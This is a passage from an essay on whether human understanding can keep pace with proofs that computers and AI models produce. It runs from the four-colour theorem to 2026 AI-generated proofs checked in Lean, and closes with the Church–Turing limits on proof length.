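Here $A_0$ is the starting level and c is a constant. The growth rate falls towards zero, but A eventually passes any limit. If technology doubles in the first 7 years, it reaches four times its starting level after 63 years, eight times after 511 and sixteen times after 4,095. If researchers instead found half of what was left each year, progress would also slow, but their discoveries would never exceed a fixed total. We can't tell from a few decades of falling productivity which of these curves we are on.

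Chips are also an imperfect measure of understanding. Transistors can't shrink below the size of an atom, so engineers will eventually be unable to make them smaller, however much they understand. A limit on one technology doesn't limit what people can explain, just as the limits of candles didn't stop lighting from improving.

### Can people understand a proof they can't read?

Computers might keep discovery going even if people can't keep up with it. The first famous case was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by showing that every map must contain at least one of a long list of arrangements of countries. They then showed that none of these could appear in a smallest map needing five colours, so no such map exists. Checking the arrangements took a computer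 more than a thousand hours.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that nobody could look over the whole of Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem and follow each step. He thought that accepting it made mathematics partly an experimental science, because people had to trust a computer. But mathematicians already trusted each other in much the same way. The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, fills more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred people, and few if any of them have read it all. Any mathematician can follow the strategy of Appel and Haken's proof, so people understand in outline why four colours are enough, though not why each arrangement the computer checked is ruled out.

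These cases are small compared with the mathematics that machines now write. On 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of computing each. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the day after publication OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen more. About 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

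In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Only a year or two earlier, the hypothesis had been counted among Hilbert's open problems. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent checkers accepted it, and that two tools confirmed it proves the right statement. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* (2026) puts its length at roughly 250,000 pages. Reading it at a page an hour, eight hours every day, would take about 86 years.

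Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he was presenting "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". People now have excellent reason to believe that the Riemann Hypothesis is true, but most mathematicians already believed it and wanted a proof to explain why. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

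By that standard, a result that people can only verify doesn't yet count as human understanding. It doesn't count by Deutsch's standard either, because a checker's acceptance gives a reason to believe a theorem without explaining it. It is a human achievement in a weaker sense, since people built the checkers and stated the problem. Mathematicians can also use such results. According to *Математики рассказали о «странном положении» из-за решений ИИ*, mosregtoday.ru's summary of a Financial Times report, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that one of OpenAI's October proofs had simplified his own work, though he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

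The proof a computer checks can even differ from the one people read. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, as both a paper and Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but a mathematician who had worked through the paper would have been studying an argument that no computer had checked.

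Mathematicians have responded by trying to protect understanding. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), written by an advisory group on mathematics and AI, restates the norm that authors should understand and verify their own arguments. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM 2026) rejected OpenAI's claim that its release advances the subject. These views about how to do mathematics don't settle whether people could understand the new proofs if they tried.

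People can evidently understand some machine proofs. Scientific American reports that a result by OpenAI's model Astra combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019, and that a co-author of the later paper called it "creative and at the same time elementary". People may also be able to understand part of the Riemann proof. Within two days, unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had published a draft explaining its methods. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and that mathematicians are still checking. If it is correct, the 250,000 pages will be weak evidence of how hard the theorem is for people, because the first proof found needn't be the shortest.

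Understanding new results takes time, however. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates a gain of only about 50 per cent from AI that can often do hours of work in minutes. Doing mathematics includes understanding it, so the speed at which a person can understand proofs remains a limit, however fast AI produces them. If machines keep producing results faster than people can absorb them, the share of known mathematics that anyone understands could shrink even while human understanding grows.

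Some theorems also have no short proof from a given set of axioms. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement about whole numbers, whether it is a theorem. If you could calculate, from the length of any theorem, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, a program could decide this by trying every possible proof up to that limit. So whatever limit you calculate, some theorem's shortest proof exceeds it.

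For every finite mind, there are theorems whose proofs are too long for it to follow. A mind with a longer life and a larger memory than ours could follow longer proofs, so there must be theorems that it could understand from start to finish and that we could only check by machine. People can sometimes make such a proof short enough to follow by introducing a new axiom or concept. Deutsch's optimism requires that they can always do this when the theorem has an explanation worth having, but nobody has shown that they can.
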